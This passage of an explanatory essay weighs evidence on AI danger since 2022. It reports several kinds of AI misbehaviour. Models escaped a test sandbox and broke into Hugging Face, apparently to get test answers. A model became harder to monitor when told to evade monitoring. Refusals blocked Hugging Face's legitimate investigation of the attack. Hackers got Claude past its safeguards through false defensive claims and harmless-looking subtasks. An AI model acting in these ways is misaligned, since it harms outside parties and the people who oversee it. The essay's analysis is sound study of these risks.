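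The refusals also hinder scientists, however. In 2026, OpenAI left Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three comparisons on biology and medicinal chemistry because they refused most of the questions. If Musk's tweet is read as a claim about misuse, the trial is evidence against it in biology, at least up to the middle of 2025.

### Persuasion

An AI that could persuade people of almost anything would be dangerous even if it couldn't carry out cyberattacks or help make biological weapons. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, involving 6,923 people, that compared AI with human persuaders. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions,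 who had chosen the topics and prepared in advance. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a conversation about an unrelated topic did, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than they did.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from writing faster and at greater length. It wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did. The donations are more worrying than a change on a rating scale because people gave their money.

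The researchers set up all of these conversations, however, and anyone who wants to use AI to sway an election would still have to get voters to talk to it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that once people were in a conversation, leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Musk's Grok was the least persuasive model tested.

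### Acting beyond instructions

The loss-of-control reading depends on what a model does without being asked, and tests of what it can do provide little evidence of that. After one of its tests led to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a very hard or impossible hacking task and records whether it attacks anything outside the permitted target. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked something outside the target 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, which was better at hacking, never did.

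This is encouraging because it suggests that developers can make a model more capable without making it more likely to overstep. But OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, and a good result is weaker evidence about failures that nobody has thought of. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when testers told it to evade monitoring, partly because it can solve problems with fewer written steps. When a model writes down less of its reasoning, people have less chance of noticing a bad plan before the model acts on it.

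### Forecasts of AGI and of extinction

Two founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, think that AGI is close. Demis Hassabis expects it within two to three years, according to an October 2026 report in the Free Press Journal, and uses the term to mean AI with the full range of human abilities. His standard is high. He has proposed testing whether an AI with only the knowledge available in 1911 could work out general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915, and hardly any human could have done that.

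Shane Legg uses a lower standard, "Minimal AGI", which is roughly an artificial agent that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. The news site Digg reported that in November 2026 Legg put the chance of this before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. The two forecasts are broadly compatible, since a system could reach Legg's standard a year or two before Hassabis's. Both would fall well within the decade that Altman mentioned in 2022. Hassabis and Legg know the research first-hand, but they have also spent their careers trying to build AGI, which may make them too optimistic about when they will succeed.

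Test results are mixed on how close dangerously strong AI is. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which requires a model to find its way around unfamiliar environments, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work. In September 2026, according to Live Science, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. This is evidence of great strength but not of danger, since a proof about fluid flow is harmless.

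Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the risk of human extinction from AI at above 10% within a decade. He also considers current models low-risk, as the Center for AI Safety reported in September 2026. The two views are compatible because the first is mostly about systems that do not exist yet. If, for illustration, the risk were 0.01% in the first year and doubled each year, it would add up to about 10% over ten years, with roughly half of that in the final year. Someone who accepted those numbers could use today's models without much worry and still want companies to change course soon, because making more powerful systems safe may take years.

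The 10% figure is a personal judgement that no experiment can confirm, unlike a score on ExploitGym. There are no past extinctions by AI from which to calculate a rate, and other experts may weigh the same evidence very differently. If Hubinger is right on both counts, "dangerously strong AI" in the loss-of-control sense had still not arrived almost four years after the tweet, but Musk was right to worry that it was coming.

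## Attacks, accidents and official responses since 2022

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In June 2025 Anthropic found someone using its Claude models to help break into computer networks, with people still directing the work. In mid-September it detected a campaign in which Claude did most of the hacking itself. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-backed group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

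Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and letting it continue. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, but the hackers got around the training by claiming to be security professionals doing defensive tests and by splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless individually.

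The account rests on Anthropic's own records of how people used Claude. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces that outside researchers could check. It also had something to gain, since the report recommends AI to network defenders. But Anthropic was admitting that spies had used its product to get into government agencies, which a company would be unlikely to invent.

The figure of 80 to 90% is AI's share of the work, and its share of the harm was probably smaller. A well-funded state group could presumably have attacked these targets with its own staff, and this one mostly used standard tools that anyone can download. Claude also reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. AI clearly gave them scale, because Claude could work on many targets at once, faster than any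 human team. Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups could now attempt attacks of this size. That may be right, but this campaign is weak evidence for it because an experienced group ran it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented incident supporting the loss-of-control reading came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing some of its models on ExploitGym with their safeguards weakened. The models escaped the closed test environment OpenAI meant to keep them in and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test.

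Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an AI agent had run the attack from start to finish. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public. It did not yet know whose agent was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent had been running on its models, including an unreleased prototype. A week later OpenAI added that the models had also got into accounts on four other online services.

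Hugging Face, the victim, and OpenAI, the company at fault, have both confirmed the main facts, so this case is much better established than the espionage case. There is some doubt about when OpenAI noticed the attack. OpenAI wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July and cites a Reuters report that OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face's disclosure.

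AI did nearly all the work in this attack, including choosing the target. People still made the break-in possible, because OpenAI told the models to hack, weakened their safeguards and failed to watch them closely enough. The models were also being tested rather than used as an ordinary product. But Hugging Face was a real company outside the test, and the attack went against the operators' wishes.

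The damage was modest. Most of the agent's roughly 17,600 actions achieved nothing, and it tried potentially destructive commands only in a mode that simulates the result. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is reassuring about the models' aims but less reassuring about OpenAI's control over them, since the company did not choose how careful they would be.

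### The charge that it was marketing

OpenAI called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and presented its response as a partnership with Hugging Face. Timnit Gebru, a critic of the pause letter, called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, told Straight Arrow that it was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*). Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, said that both companies came out of it looking great.

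None of the three denied that the break-in happened. Gebru objected that talk of "rogue" models distracted from what OpenAI had done, and Hutchins called the company "completely reckless" for running the models with fewer safeguards and poor monitoring. They saw the incident as more serious than OpenAI made it sound, at least in terms of the company's responsibility.

The order of events makes it very hard to believe that the whole affair was a stunt, as some people on Bluesky claimed. Hugging Face disclosed the breach five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible, and had reported it to law enforcement without knowing which company's model was involved. The day before OpenAI came forward, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described it as one of the first documented attacks led by an AI agent. A stunt would have required OpenAI to risk prosecution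 for hacking a partner, or Hugging Face to mislead law enforcement.

The dates are a weaker answer to Gebru and Hutchins, because OpenAI could still choose how to describe a breach it had not planned. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* conceded that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but doubted that the benefit outweighed the cost of having a model that might attack other companies. The article disclosed that its writer's fiancé works at Anthropic. Readers can accept the facts that Hugging Face established even if they discount OpenAI's description of the breach.

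### The attacks of autumn 2026

The misuse reading depends on people who want to do harm, and in autumn 2026 several governments reported that such people were using AI agents much more. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents. CyberScoop reported that the attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial models. The centre had earlier forecast that AI would almost certainly make attacks more frequent and effective by 2027, according to Electronic Specifier's *NCSC warns that AI will lead to more cyber attacks*.

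The centre called the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but did not think they were new in kind. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Its earlier figures show that Britain already had a serious problem before the rise. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reported in the spring that the number of nationally significant incidents had held roughly steady since the previous October, and that the centre traced most of them to hostile states.

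Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to the Nippon.com article *Double Trouble*. In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total does not show how many attackers used AI or would have failed without it. One weakness in a widely used product can also lead many organisations to file reports at once.

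On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before websites could install the fixes. According to TechTarget, organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites.

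Five days later, on 26 October, SC Media UK wrote that nobody had reported the feared wave of break-ins, although attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. Rubrik, which sells protection against such attacks and so has a commercial interest, wrote that attackers had been testing ways to use the flaws before a fix existed. Such testing is far short of taking over a large part of the web. Precautions caused the disruption to websites. AI's clearest contribution was to help honest researchers find the flaws.

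The FBI issued its own warning on 5 December. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) quoted the agency as saying that campaigns using AI had targeted critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. The FBI wrote "SI-enabled", for "super intelligence", because an executive order requires it to use that term for AI, so the wording is not evidence that the attackers had anything beyond ordinary AI.

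Much of the warning concerns ARTEX, a free AI tool for penetration testing, in which organisations hire people to attack their systems to find weak points. Criminals were misusing it within weeks of its release in July. The FBI said it showed a shift to "largely automated cyberattacks" (Constantin, 2026). GitHub, which hosted ARTEX, no longer carried it after 8 October, but this did little to contain it. A search of internet data from June to late November found 8,427 ARTEX control pages, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal (ThreatRoundup, 2026). Some of these pages belonged to researchers and legitimate testers.

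People still choose the targets and supervise these attacks. The FBI named no victims and gave no number of incidents, so outsiders cannot judge how much damage the campaigns did. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gave the FBI's account some support that week when it said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal, state and local bodies. Not every recent failure can be blamed on AI, since officials attributed most of that autumn's outages at US agencies and Microsoft to technical faults, as Skinner noted.

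These reports are good evidence that AI made hacking cheaper and more common, but weak evidence that it enabled attacks skilled people could not have carried out before. That is enough to support a modest version of the misuse reading of Musk's tweet, because an increase in ordinary break-ins can do a great deal of harm.

### Models and findings kept from the public

On 7 April 2026, before the autumn attacks, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that the model's hacking abilities made it too dangerous to release publicly. It warned that the consequences for economies and national security "could be severe" (quoted in Tripathi, *Securing Businesses in the Post-Mythos World*). Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 12 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software first. *Mythos, Measured* (Mundakkal, 2026) traces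 271 fixes in one version of the Firefox browser to a single evaluation with Mythos.

Those fixes show that the model's ability was useful, and that restricted access can turn a dangerous capability into a defence. They also partly answer the charge of marketing, since the flaws that Mozilla repaired in Firefox, its browser, were real. Holding back a product usually costs money, which also weakens the charge, though limiting a model to selected organisations attracts attention. Ahmad (2026), in *Mythos AI is a cybersecurity threat*, accepted that the model was a threat but argued that it did not change the basic rules of security.

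In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to share models with the government for evaluation before wider release, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026). Platformer reported that the administration had also made companies limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release. After the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to slow down or shut off their systems. The bill cites the incident as an example, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

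Such limits can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, the models refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. It said it was not arguing against safeguards, but advised other defenders to have a model they can run themselves ready before an attack.

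OpenAI tightened its test environment, which slowed its research somewhat, and shut down the prototype involved. Under its own rules, if a model reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the company would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Platformer asked whether the models in the break-in had reached that level, and OpenAI did not answer.

By December the companies were withholding research findings as well as models. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government about weaknesses that their AI had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. According to a summary on Digg, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement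 of 5 December. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

Outsiders cannot check how serious the weaknesses are while the details stay secret. But if the report about the agency is right, people who were not selling an AI model took them seriously. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. No one has reported harm from the findings, and the case for caution is based on how someone could use them.

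### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against inferring danger directly from ability. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. It argues that people can keep control of AI and that its effects on society, though not small, will take decades because organisations need time to build products and change how they work.

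Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished capability from power, which they defined as the ability to change one's environment. They argued that an AI can do serious damage only if its capability gives it power, and that people can prevent this by restricting what a system can access, monitoring it and making its actions reversible. They therefore put less trust in attempts to give AI good aims, and argued that capability tests alone provide little evidence about safety.

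Several of these events fit the argument well. Mythos could find hundreds of flaws, and defenders used it to fix them. The PHP flaws affected a language that most websites use, but attackers had not exploited them on a large scale by 26 October. In Britain, ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all the attacks. In September, Johnson (2026) reported in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* that security experts were making much the same point.

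Hacking is a hard case for the theory, though, because a system that can break into computers can use that capability to get power. OpenAI's models obtained access to Hugging Face by themselves, without permission. Slow adoption also offers little protection. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt anything. The outcome then depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. They argued that restricting models could gain only a few months, which governments should use to strengthen places such as schools and hospitals.

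Kapoor and Narayanan revised their position again after the Hugging Face incident. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking, and had paid too little attention to accidents during testing. But they pointed out that the agents had misbehaved while they were still far from causing serious harm and poor at hiding what they had done, which gave people a chance to respond. They thought that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in, but that more capable agents would need better ones.

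That essay appeared on 14 September, as the attacks in Britain were increasing. It warned that AI agents might soon make widespread hacking possible and called for urgent action. The reports of October and November support its warning better than they support the calmer essay of 2025. They are still consistent with the distinction between capability and harm, because the damage depended on weak defences, but the organisations with the weakest defences are often the least able to improve them.
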